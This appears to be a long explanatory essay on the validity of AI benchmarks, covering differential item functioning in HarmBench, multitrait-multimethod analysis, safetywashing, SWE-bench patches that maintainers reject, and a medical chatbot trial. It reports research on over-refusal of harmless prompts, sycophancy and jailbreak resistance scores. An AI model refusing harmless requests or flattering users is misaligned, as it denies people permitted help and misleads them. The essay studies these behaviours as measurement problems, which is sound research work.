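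Models with the same full score can refuse very different shares of each type of request. A model that refuses 90% of the standard and contextual requests but only 30% of the copyright ones would score 75%. A second model that refuses 70% of the standard and contextual requests and 90% of the copyright ones would also score 75%, but it would comply with three times as many of the requests that could get somebody hurt.

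### Do equally able models answer an item differently?

If an item measures only refusal, two models with the same tendency to refuse should have the same chance of passing it, whoever built them. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning (DIF). Testing for DIF requires comparing models with the same tendency to refuse, because a difference in average scores may only mean that one developer's models refuse more.

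Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and, for each item, compared the two groups' odds of passing within each band. If 8 of 10 OpenAI models in a band pass an item and 4 of 8 Anthropic models do, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, which gives an odds ratio of 4. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the results from the three bands into one odds ratio per item.

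With 398 items, some ratios will be large by luck. The researchers simulated 5,000 tables of responses in which the developer made no difference and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged a real item only if its ratio was beyond the 95th percentile of those extremes.

Under the Mantel-Haenszel method, matching models on the single HarmBench score produced 13 flagged items. Scoring standard, contextual and copyright items separately, and matching models on the relevant score, left only 1. The same change reduced the flags from 17 to 2 under a second method, based on logistic regression. Matching by harm topic left 2 flags under Mantel-Haenszel, both for cybercrime, and 5 under logistic regression. Most of the apparent difference between developers therefore goes away when the items are scored in separate groups.

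Stewart and colleagues also report a looser test, which judges each item against its own 95th percentile and should therefore flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance. It flagged 94 items under the single score and 50 under the three separate scores, a large drop but still more than twice the number expected by chance.

Finer matching can also conceal a real difference. Suppose one developer had trained its models to be unusually strict about copyright. Matching on the total score would flag the copyright items. Matching on the copyright score would compare those models only with equally strict models from other developers, so the flags would disappear even though the developers differ. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not rule out differences between developers. In either case, the total score leaves out something about the models that affects their answers.

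The same comparison between closed and open-weight models flagged no items under the strict test, even though the closed models passed 77.6% of items and the open ones 50.7%. The open models did worse across the items, in roughly the way their lower ability predicts.

The pool of models limits all of these results. Eighty-one models are few for 398 items, and many of them are related. Four of Anthropic's 11 entries are two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, each tested with and without extended reasoning. Models from one developer share training methods, so a single quirk can appear in several of them and look like independent evidence. That may have inflated the number of DIF flags, and it could also make a pattern shared by one developer's models look like an extra dimension. The hidden responses came from the same 81 models as the visible ones, so the test does not show that three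 variables would predict the answers of a new developer's model. The results also depend on HELM's two judges, since Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring.

### The same problem in depression scales

The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists nine symptoms of major depression, and a diagnosis requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. Researchers commonly add up ratings of the symptoms and treat the total as the severity of one condition, a practice psychiatrists have long argued about.

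*Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (Fried and Nesse, 2014) looked at 3,703 outpatients at the start of STAR*D, a large study of depression treatments, and counted 1,030 different combinations of symptoms. The most common combination appeared in only 1.8% of the patients, and 501 appeared in only one patient each. Controlling for overall severity did not reduce the variety.

The number of combinations depends partly on how finely researchers divide the symptoms. Nine yes-or-no symptoms can form at most 512 combinations, so Fried and Nesse must have split some of them, presumably into opposites such as insomnia and oversleeping. In *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, Spiller, Duek and colleagues used a nine-item questionnaire and found 222 combinations among 46,259 people with depression. National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* reports that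 the ten most common combinations covered 55.4% of these people, and argues that Fried and Nesse's conclusion was too strong.

Neither count tests whether depression is one dimension, because a single dimension is compatible with many different symptom profiles. In item response theory, a person's level of depression changes only the chance of each symptom, so people at the same level will report many different combinations, just as ten coin tosses can come out in 1,024 ways. Under the Rasch model, two patients with the same total score get the same estimated severity whichever symptoms they have.

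Fried and colleagues (2016) provide better evidence in *Measuring depression over time . . . Or not?*. They analysed four common depression scales using data from 3,509 people across two studies. Each scale needed at least three latent variables, and the structure changed over time, usually becoming simpler as people got better. This resembles differential item functioning (DIF), except that the comparison is between two dates rather than two developers. If a patient's total falls from 20 to 15, the two totals may not measure the same thing.

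High internal consistency does not show that a score measures one thing. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, a reliability estimate that increases with the number of items and their average correlation. In *Mood Instability and Irritability as Core Symptoms of Major Depression*, the nine standard symptoms had alphas of 0.70 and 0.67 in two samples, but a Rasch analysis found that they did not form one dimension. Alpha can be much higher even when a test measures two unrelated things. If 20 items fall into two groups of 10, with correlations of 0.5 within each group and none between the groups, alpha is 0.86.

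In a later review, *Depression sum-scores don't add up* (2015), Fried and Nesse accept that a total still gives a rough idea of how unwell someone is, because the first latent variable usually explains much more than the others. A rough idea may be enough to decide who should see a doctor, but it is a poor basis for looking for genes behind depression.

### When failing the test does not matter

The Apgar score gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs: heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A baby with a slow heartbeat needs attention whether or not such babies also tend to have poor muscle tone. The signs may well correlate, but they don't have to for the score to be useful, because it adds up problems that matter in their own right.

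The Apgar score is an index, like the cost-of-living index, rather than a scale. Fried, in *Depression scales are not unidimensional or measurement invariant*, explains the difference using measles. Measles causes its symptoms, so the symptoms are evidence of the disease, and a score that counts them works as a scale. An index is only a sum of problems, although people with more problems are probably doing worse. Stochl and colleagues, writing about mental health questionnaires, say a sum score can be interpreted meaningfully only if it measures a single dimension, which is right for scales but too strict for indexes.

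The distinction affects how people should read clinical trials. Antidepressants can cause insomnia, fatigue and changes in appetite, which are also symptoms of depression. If a drug lifts a patient's mood but ruins their sleep, the total score may stay the same. That total has missed a real improvement if it is a scale of depression, but it may be correct if it is an index of the patient's troubles, since one trouble has replaced another.

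The designers of an index still have to defend its contents and weights. Fried and Nesse report that sad mood accounted for 20.9% of the explained variation in how well depressed patients functioned, and oversleeping for 0.9%. Giving the two symptoms equal points is hard to defend if the total is supposed to measure how much depression disrupts someone's life. Similarly, anyone who keeps using the HarmBench score as an index of safety would have to explain why copyright makes up a quarter of it.

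### What a single dimension leaves open

Suppose someone revised HarmBench until one latent variable, θ, predicted the answers as well as several and no item showed DIF. θ would be whatever makes models differ consistently across those prompts, which might not be a tendency to refuse harmful requests. If every prompt contained an alarming word such as "bomb", θ might be sensitivity to alarming words.

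Two attributes can also look like one when they are strongly correlated among the test-takers. Height and vocabulary would look like a single dimension among schoolchildren but not among adults. If the developers who train hardest for refusal also build the most capable models, a refusal test could combine refusal and capability in a single θ, and no analysis of those models' results would separate them.

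Researchers usually name a latent variable by looking at the items that depend on it most. Rivera and colleagues found three latent variables in their eight benchmarks and called them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together, the three variables explained 77% of the variation between models. The researchers say they chose the names by eye and that the names need more validation. They could test whether "refusal strictness" is really a response to alarming words by giving the models harmless requests that contain the same words. A model that reacts to the words rather than the danger will refuse those requests too.

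## Comparing the score with other measures

Researchers can gather convergent and discriminant evidence without any record of real harm by running the same models through several tests. But two tests can agree because they work in the same way rather than because they measure the same construct. Suppose two benchmarks use a language model to judge the answers, and the judge gives higher scores to long, polite replies. Models that write such replies will do well on both benchmarks, even if one is meant to measure refusal and the other bias.

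### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to separate the two kinds of agreement. *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)* (Fiske, 1997) later summarised it: a researcher measures each of several traits (constructs on which people differ) by the same set of methods and looks at all the correlations together. The methods should differ from one another as much as possible. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives the example of ratings by parents, peers and teachers.

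In an invented example, a researcher tests 50 language models for refusal and for bias. Each construct has a multiple-choice test, in which the model picks one of several replies, and an open-ended test, in which the model writes a reply and another language model judges it.

| | Refusal, multiple choice | Refusal, judge | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
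| Refusal, judge | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
| Bias, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Bias, judge | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The researcher reads the others in three steps:

1. **Same construct, different methods.** The two refusal tests correlate at 0.35, and so do the two bias tests. With 50 models this is probably above zero (the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.57), but it is low for tests that are supposed to measure the same thing.
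2. **Different constructs, different methods.** These correlations are 0.20. The figure of 0.35 is higher, as it should be, so the two refusal tests do share something that a refusal test and a bias test don't.
3. **Different constructs, same method.** These correlations are 0.60. They should be lower than 0.35 and they are much higher.

A model's score on the multiple-choice refusal test is therefore a better predictor of its multiple-choice bias score than of its judged refusal score. If the influences on a score add up, the table also shows how large each one is. All four tests share 0.20 of their variance. A shared construct adds 0.15 (0.35 − 0.20), and a shared method adds more than twice as much, 0.40 (0.60 − 0.20). The remainder is 0.15 for random error and 0.10 for factors specific to each test. A researcher who had run only the two judged tests would have seen a correlation of 0.60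 and might have concluded that models with good safety training are both less biased and better at refusing.

### Allowing for unreliable scores

Random error makes a correlation look weaker than it is, because noise in one score has nothing to do with noise in the other. The standard correction divides by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

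If two benchmarks correlate at 0.42 and have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.42 / √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.65. The divisor, also about 0.65, is the highest correlation these two benchmarks could be expected to show even if they measured exactly the same thing.

The correction can change which tests appear most closely related. Suppose the first of those benchmarks, a safety test with a reliability of 0.7, is also compared with a maths benchmark whose reliability is 0.95. Before correction, it correlates at 0.50 with the maths benchmark and 0.42 with the other safety test. After correction, the correlations are 0.61 with maths and 0.65 with the other safety test, which is now the closer match. Capability benchmarks may well be more reliable than safety benchmarks, so raw correlations can make a safety test look more like a capability test than it is.

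The formula removes only random error. In the invented matrix it raises 0.35 to 0.41 and 0.60 to 0.71, and the method still dominates. The result is also sensitive to the reliability estimates. Underestimating them at 0.5 and 0.4 would have turned the same 0.42 into 0.94. Reliability depends on the group of models as well as the test. Among nearly equal models, the true differences shrink while the error stays the same size, so a reliability estimated on a mixed group will be too high for a group of similar leading models. Marsh and colleagues have extended Campbell and Fiske's framework to compare latent correlations, which a statistical model estimates with the random error removed.

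### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies this reasoning to 56 real benchmarks, which its researchers ran on 53 models. Seventeen covered four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 covered seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, bias, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and detection of unsafe content). The researchers grouped the benchmarks by concept themselves, because nobody had designed them to fill a matrix and many come with only a vague account of what they measure. They then compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

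They first dropped eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, and on the other four, a model's rank depended on whether it produced the expected output format. On one of those four, a reasoning test called bAbI, models were instructed to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average correlation between those measuring the same concept was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. For refusal, bias and detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

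The researchers also looked at individual answers on the 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one latent variable to both, then a separate variable to each, and checked which version better predicted held-out answers. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a statistical model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen fail. For benchmarks with the same concept, separate variables raised AUC by 0.012 in capability and 0.032 in safety. The difference is modest but too large to be chance.

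Because the safety benchmarks agree only weakly, a buyer can't treat two "bias" scores as interchangeable. The researchers say that weak agreement doesn't mean the benchmarks are badly made. Two bias tests may use different definitions of bias, and each may measure its own definition well.

The capability benchmarks have the opposite problem. On average, two reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other no better than a reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark. Only summarisation was distinct from the other abilities. In language models, "reasoning" and "knowledge" may be the same ability, or two abilities that improve together. The study can't show which, because the researchers did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing the benchmarks, as they acknowledge.

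#### Format against concept

To look for method effects, the researchers tested what predicts how strongly pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks correlate. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and free responses graded by a language model. In a regression with both predictors, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model graded the responses, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

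This is weaker evidence than it looks, because format and concept mostly vary together in these data. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does. The exception is SG-Bench's multiple-choice test, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the judged refusal tests. A method effect would produce this pattern, but this is only one benchmark. Campbell and Fiske's design requires measuring every concept in every format. That would take both a multiple-choice and a judged version of each safety test, and nobody has built these yet.

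The bias benchmarks come closer to the proper design because several of them score gender and race separately. If "gender bias" is a single trait, a model's gender score on BBQ, a question-answering test, should agree with its gender score on another benchmark, DecodingTrust. But gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than gender scores from different benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72. Part of that difference may come from different definitions of bias rather than from format, but either way the choice of benchmark matters much more than whether the score is for gender or race.

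A shared judge could also produce agreement. The researchers regraded four benchmarks with Llama-3.3-70B instead of their default judge, Qwen3-30B, and none of the main results changed by more than 0.06. The findings therefore don't depend on a quirk specific to Qwen, but they could still depend on quirks that Qwen and Llama share, because a single model judged all four benchmarks each time.

Scoring rules can also change what a test measures. WMDP uses questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security to measure what a model knows. The study counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. It could not have scored above 33.4% however much it knew, so its score mostly measured how often it refused.

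#### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal were one pair of safety concepts that did prove distinct. Over-refusal benchmarks credit models for answering harmless prompts, often ones that sound dangerous, and their average correlation with refusal benchmarks was −0.42. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones. (Al Hasan and Biswas had too few models to rule out a correlation of this size.) OR-Bench, XSTest and SGXSTest each supply both kinds of score, using the same judge. A shared method would normally push the two scores in the same direction, so it is unlikely to explain the negative correlation.

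Giving refusal and over-refusal separate latent variables raised AUC at the level of individual answers by 0.062, the largest gain for any two concepts. The gain was only 0.021 between refusal benchmarks and 0.010 between over-refusal benchmarks.

Even so, refusal and over-refusal may both reflect a single tendency towards caution, which would raise one score and lower the other. The study's one-variable model can't represent a variable that works in opposite directions on two benchmarks. The researchers dealt with this elsewhere by reversing the scores on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability, but they don't describe doing the same for over-refusal. If they reversed the over-refusal scores and most of the 0.062 disappeared, caution would be the simpler explanation.

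The researchers split the models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of nine results held in both groups, so the main findings don't come only from older models. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks grew from 0.21 in the older group to 0.38 in the newer one. The study includes only single-exchange tests with automatic scoring, so it provides no evidence about benchmarks for AI agents.

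### Safety scores that follow capability

BBQ matters more than most of these benchmarks because AI companies rely on it. Of the bias benchmarks in the study's collection, it was the only one that OpenAI used for GPT-5 or that Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

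*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tests this suspicion by subtracting BBQ accuracy's average correlation with other bias benchmarks from its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring the signs of the correlations. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. By the same calculation, OR-Bench correlated more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any capability the researchers tried, by at least 0.52.

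There was already evidence of this problem. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score for 26 chat models. They built the score from 12 capability benchmarks, using the weighted combination that best captures how the models differ, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. Some of their correlations with it, scored so that higher always means safer, were:

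| Benchmark | Intended target | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Not discriminating in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −0.67 |
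| WMDP (biology) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. A developer could do this with TruthfulQA just by training a larger model.

They also found that BBQ's two kinds of questions test very different things. Scores on the questions that supply the facts needed to answer them correlated with capability at 0.77. On the ambiguous questions, like the one about the gym, the correlation was −0.37. The later study averaged accuracy over both kinds, so reading comprehension may explain part of its result.

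Ren and colleagues are right that WMDP is a poor tool for safetywashing, because a developer can't improve a model's score by making the model more capable. But as discriminant evidence, a correlation of −0.88 with capability is as bad as one of 0.88. WMDP scores rank models in nearly the reverse order of their capability, which is unsurprising for a test of knowledge.

A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark fails to measure its target, since better models may really hold fewer misconceptions. Someone can use TruthfulQA to decide which model to trust on medical myths, but not to find out whether a developer's safety work achieved anything. A low correlation proves even less, because random numbers would also have one.

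Sometimes a designer can take capability out of the score directly. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model answers every question with 90% confidence and gets 90% right, and another answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Yet the Brier score, a common measure based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives them 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. It is the sum of two parts:

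Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the stated confidence and p is how often the model is right at that confidence. The first part is calibration error, which is zero for both models, and the second mostly reflects accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a measure based on the first part alone.

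Few safety scores can be split up so neatly, and the usual alternative is to adjust for capability statistically. Two benchmarks that each correlate at 0.7 with general ability will correlate at 0.49 with each other (0.7 × 0.7) even if they have nothing else in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Kearns (2025), examined how model size affects scores on 19 groups of reasoning tasks, using 4,395 models. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's number of parameters, so size explained some of the agreement but not most of it.

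Kearns also argues that the "general ability" other researchers find in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for size. In a standard analysis, one latent variable accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's own model, where size influences the latent variables and scores rise along an S-shaped curve, the three largest variables accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version that kept the curve and left out size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to be why one variable no longer dominates. Kearns's model also predicted unseen tasks slightly better than a rival method, though the difference was not statistically significant.

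The size-adjusted figure describes models of equal size, so it leaves out the difference that matters to a customer choosing between a small model and a large one. The adjustment also works only where developers publish parameter counts, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability because of their training. Kearns's tasks include no safety benchmarks, so we don't know how much of the agreement among such benchmarks would remain after adjusting for size.

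### Agreement with another unproven proxy

Few AI benchmarks, if any, have been through a full validation, so the designers of a new one can usually compare it only with others whose own validity is in doubt. Suppose a new benchmark A correlates at 0.7 with an established benchmark B, and B correlates at 0.7 with the target. It is tempting to conclude that A must be a fairly good measure of the target. In fact, the correlation between A and the target can be anything within these limits:

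r(A, B) × r(B, target) ± √((1 − r(A, B)²) × (1 − r(B, target)²))

With both correlations at 0.7 this is 0.49 ± 0.51, or from about −0.02 to 1.

The lower end is easy to reach. For example, B might be a judged honesty test in which half of the variation in scores comes from honesty and the other half from fluent writing, which the judge rewards by mistake. If A measures only fluent writing and has no connection with honesty, B still correlates at about 0.71 with both honesty and A, and it correlates with A only because of the judge's mistake.

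Much stronger correlations give more assurance. If both are 0.8, the lower limit is 0.28, and if both are 0.9, it is 0.62. Adding links to the chain lowers the limit. If the correlations between A and B, B and C, and C and the target are each 0.7, the correlation between A and the target could be as low as −0.73.

Most real cases will fall between these limits. If the errors in A are unrelated to the errors in B, the answer is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. But designers often borrow prompts, formats and judges from earlier benchmarks, and the errors carry over. Usually nobody knows B's correlation with the target either, so even the limits can't be calculated.

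### When agreement is strong evidence

Agreement between two measures is good evidence when they would go wrong for different reasons, as mercury and gas thermometers do. For refusal, a multiple-choice test, a judged test and a team of people who spend a week trying to get help with something dangerous would make a reasonable set. Each has weaknesses: a model may pick the safe option and then behave differently when it writes freely, a judge may mistake a lecture for a refusal, and the team may be unskilled. It is hard to see why those three faults would favour the same models. (Diagnostic tests that miss the same patients cause similar trouble in medicine.)

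With three such measures, researchers can estimate how good each one is without observing the target. If the errors are independent, then:

r(A, target) = √(r(A, B) × r(A, C) / r(B, C))

Correlations of 0.56 between A and B, 0.48 between A and C, and 0.42 between B and C imply that A correlates at 0.8 with whatever the three have in common. This common element may not be the intended target. If more capable models do better on all three, it may be capability, and the researchers still need a fourth measure to rule that out.

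Agreement is also stronger evidence when someone predicted it. The 48 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* form 1,128 pairs, and if none of them were related, about 56 would still pass the usual 5% test of significance. Someone who looks at the correlations first can find an explanation for most of them. The researchers suspected BBQ in advance because an earlier analysis of other data had linked it to reasoning. But they chose to test DecodingTrust-Fair after seeing in their own results that it correlated strongly with knowledge benchmarks. That benchmark asks models to guess whether a person earns over $50,000 and penalises differences between groups. They found it closer to knowledge than to bias by 0.14 (p = 0.002), and they offer a plausible explanation, that a model that knows more about real inequality may guess in line with it. The p-value still overstates the evidence,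 because they used the same data to form the hypothesis and to test it.

Health researchers have made prediction a formal requirement. COSMIN, an international initiative that sets standards for health measurement, publishes guidelines for reviewing questionnaires in which patients report their own symptoms or wellbeing. To assess construct validity, reviewers compare each correlation with a hypothesis. A result counts for the questionnaire if it matches the hypothesis and against it if it doesn't. If there was no hypothesis, the rating is a question mark, however strong the correlation. A common rule requires at least 75% of the results to match.

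Many studies report correlations without prior hypotheses, so the reviewers write the hypotheses themselves. This lets them judge every questionnaire against the same expectations, but it protects against hindsight only if they write the hypotheses before reading the results.

AI developers could adopt the same practice at almost no cost. Before running any models, the designers of a new judged refusal benchmark might predict that it will:

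- correlate at 0.6 or more with an existing judged refusal benchmark
- correlate at 0.5 or more with a multiple-choice refusal test
- correlate between −0.3 and 0.3 with MMLU, a general knowledge exam
- correlate less with a judged bias benchmark than with the multiple-choice refusal test.

Suppose the four correlations are 0.70, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.60. The predictions about the existing refusal benchmark and MMLU hold and the other two fail, so the benchmark falls short of 75%. The two that failed are also the ones that could have exposed a method effect. If the designers had instead listed eight judged refusal benchmarks and predicted a correlation of 0.6 with each, they would probably have passed easily, so a reviewer should read the predictions before counting how many held.

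## Checking the score against real outcomes

A benchmark can correlate with other benchmarks as its designers predicted and still fail to predict what happens when people use the system. To test this directly, researchers run a criterion study, in which they measure the proxy and an accepted outcome for the same systems or people and check how well the proxy predicts the outcome.

### Designing the study

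Suppose a company wants to choose between customer-service chatbots by their scores on a set of written questions. It should check those scores against the outcome it would measure directly if doing so were free and immediate, such as whether customers' problems are still solved a week later.

Researchers often settle for checking a score against human decisions because records of them already exist. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) object that recruiters make mistakes and have biases, so a screening model that shared them would look valid. They instead built pairs of résumés with a known right answer. They started with a résumé that met every requirement in a real job advert, then made a worse version by deleting some required qualifications and a better one by adding some that the employer preferred. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the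 better candidate in 96% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The right answers are hard to dispute, but they support only a narrow claim, because real applicants usually have different strengths and the imaginary ones had no job performance to check the model's choices against.

The criterion also has to be independent of the proxy. The language model that grades the test answers shouldn't also decide whether each customer's problem was solved, and people who judge the outcome shouldn't know the proxy score. The sample should cover the whole range of chatbots the company might choose from, including poor ones.

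Researchers should decide in advance what result would count against their claim. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that rankings of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) often don't hold on new tasks. The paper lists results that would refute this argument, such as a rank correlation of 0.85 or more between old and new tasks in at least two of three tests. Its best evidence so far comes from a competition that scored teams on public tasks and then on hidden ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning track and at −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution track.

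These samples are too small to settle the question. The second correlation has a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. The interval around 0.69 reaches about 0.85, the threshold Patel and colleagues set.

The last requirement is to report the size of the errors as well as the correlation. In the planning track, hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones. A correlation can't reveal such a drop, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the correlation.

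### What distorts the correlation

Random error in either the proxy or the criterion weakens the correlation between them, and researchers can correct for both, as they do when comparing two tests. But to estimate how useful the proxy will be in practice, they should correct only for error in the criterion, because the proxy's errors will still be present when people use it.

A narrow sample also weakens the correlation, which psychologists call range restriction. If the company studies only chatbots that score above 90%, the differences between their scores are small, while everything else that affects customers varies as much as before. When the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation in the narrow sample is:

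r(narrow) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation in the full range, and u is the standard deviation of the proxy scores in the narrow sample divided by their standard deviation in the full range. A correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.44 if the spread is half as wide and to 0.24 if it is a quarter as wide. The proxy is no less accurate about any particular chatbot, but it is less useful for choosing among similar ones. Studying only the best and worst chatbots is the opposite mistake. If that doubles the spread, a correlation of 0.7 rises to 0.89.

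Those two problems can make a good proxy look bad, but a contaminated criterion can do the opposite. A criterion is contaminated when its assessors have seen the proxy score. Suppose reviewers rate each chatbot after seeing its benchmark score, and each rating is 70% the reviewer's own impression and 30% the score. If impressions and scores vary by the same amount but are uncorrelated, the scores will still correlate with the ratings at 0.39. Researchers can rarely correct for this afterwards, because they don't know how much the score influenced the reviewers.

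### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code) for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. A score of 60% seems to mean that the agent can solve 60% of such problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked this interpretation against the judgement of project maintainers, who decide which patches go into the code.

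Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions are a noisy criterion. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the grader.

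The adjustment is rough, because 47 patches are too few to estimate the 68% precisely. The true figure could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted 50% between 43% and 63%. METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. But the gap remains even with a baseline of 54%, where METR's averages imply a difference of about 15 points.

The study also has a severely restricted range, since 265 of the 296 AI patches had passed the grader and only 31 had failed. It can estimate how often passing patches are acceptable but provides little evidence about failing ones. METR assumed that maintainers would reject patches that failed, and in the small sample they did review, the grader had wrongly rejected valid patches for 1 of 27 problems. A larger sample might reveal more such errors. OpenAI warns in an analysis of coding evaluations that tests taken from real projects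 can be overly strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change.

The criterion was also slightly contaminated. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader. If this had any effect, it probably made them more lenient, so it is unlikely to explain why they rejected so many patches.

These results are good evidence against reading the score as the share of problems an agent can solve acceptably. They are not evidence that the benchmark ranks models in the wrong order, and METR doesn't claim that it does. They also don't show a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, and some of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Other patches had more serious faults,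 such as breaking other code or not fixing the problem.

It's also unclear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose more slowly than pass rates, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Medical questions and members of the public

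METR's maintainers judged the AI's output directly. When a chatbot gives medical advice, the outcome also depends on what people tell it and what they do with its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Each participant read a scenario, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four other doctors had supplied the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

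When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

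The models' knowledge was lost at two stages. A model mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was missing necessary information. The larger loss came afterwards, when people left the right condition out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

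Bean and colleagues tested whether a standard benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and compared each model's accuracy on the questions for a scenario with its users' results in that scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

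The gap between exam scores and users' success rates is too large to treat a model's score as the success rate of the people who use it. The lack of correlation between the two is weaker evidence. It comes from 30 combinations of three models and ten scenarios, so the comparison mainly tests whether a model is more helpful on the topics where it scores best. A health service choosing a chatbot would want to know whether models with higher scores help patients more, and three models are far too few to tell.

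Noise in the proxy may also have hidden part of the relationship. If the 236 questions were spread evenly, each scenario had about 24, and a score of 80% on 24 questions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The researchers registered their plan for the human trial in advance, but added the tests without human users later to help explain the results.

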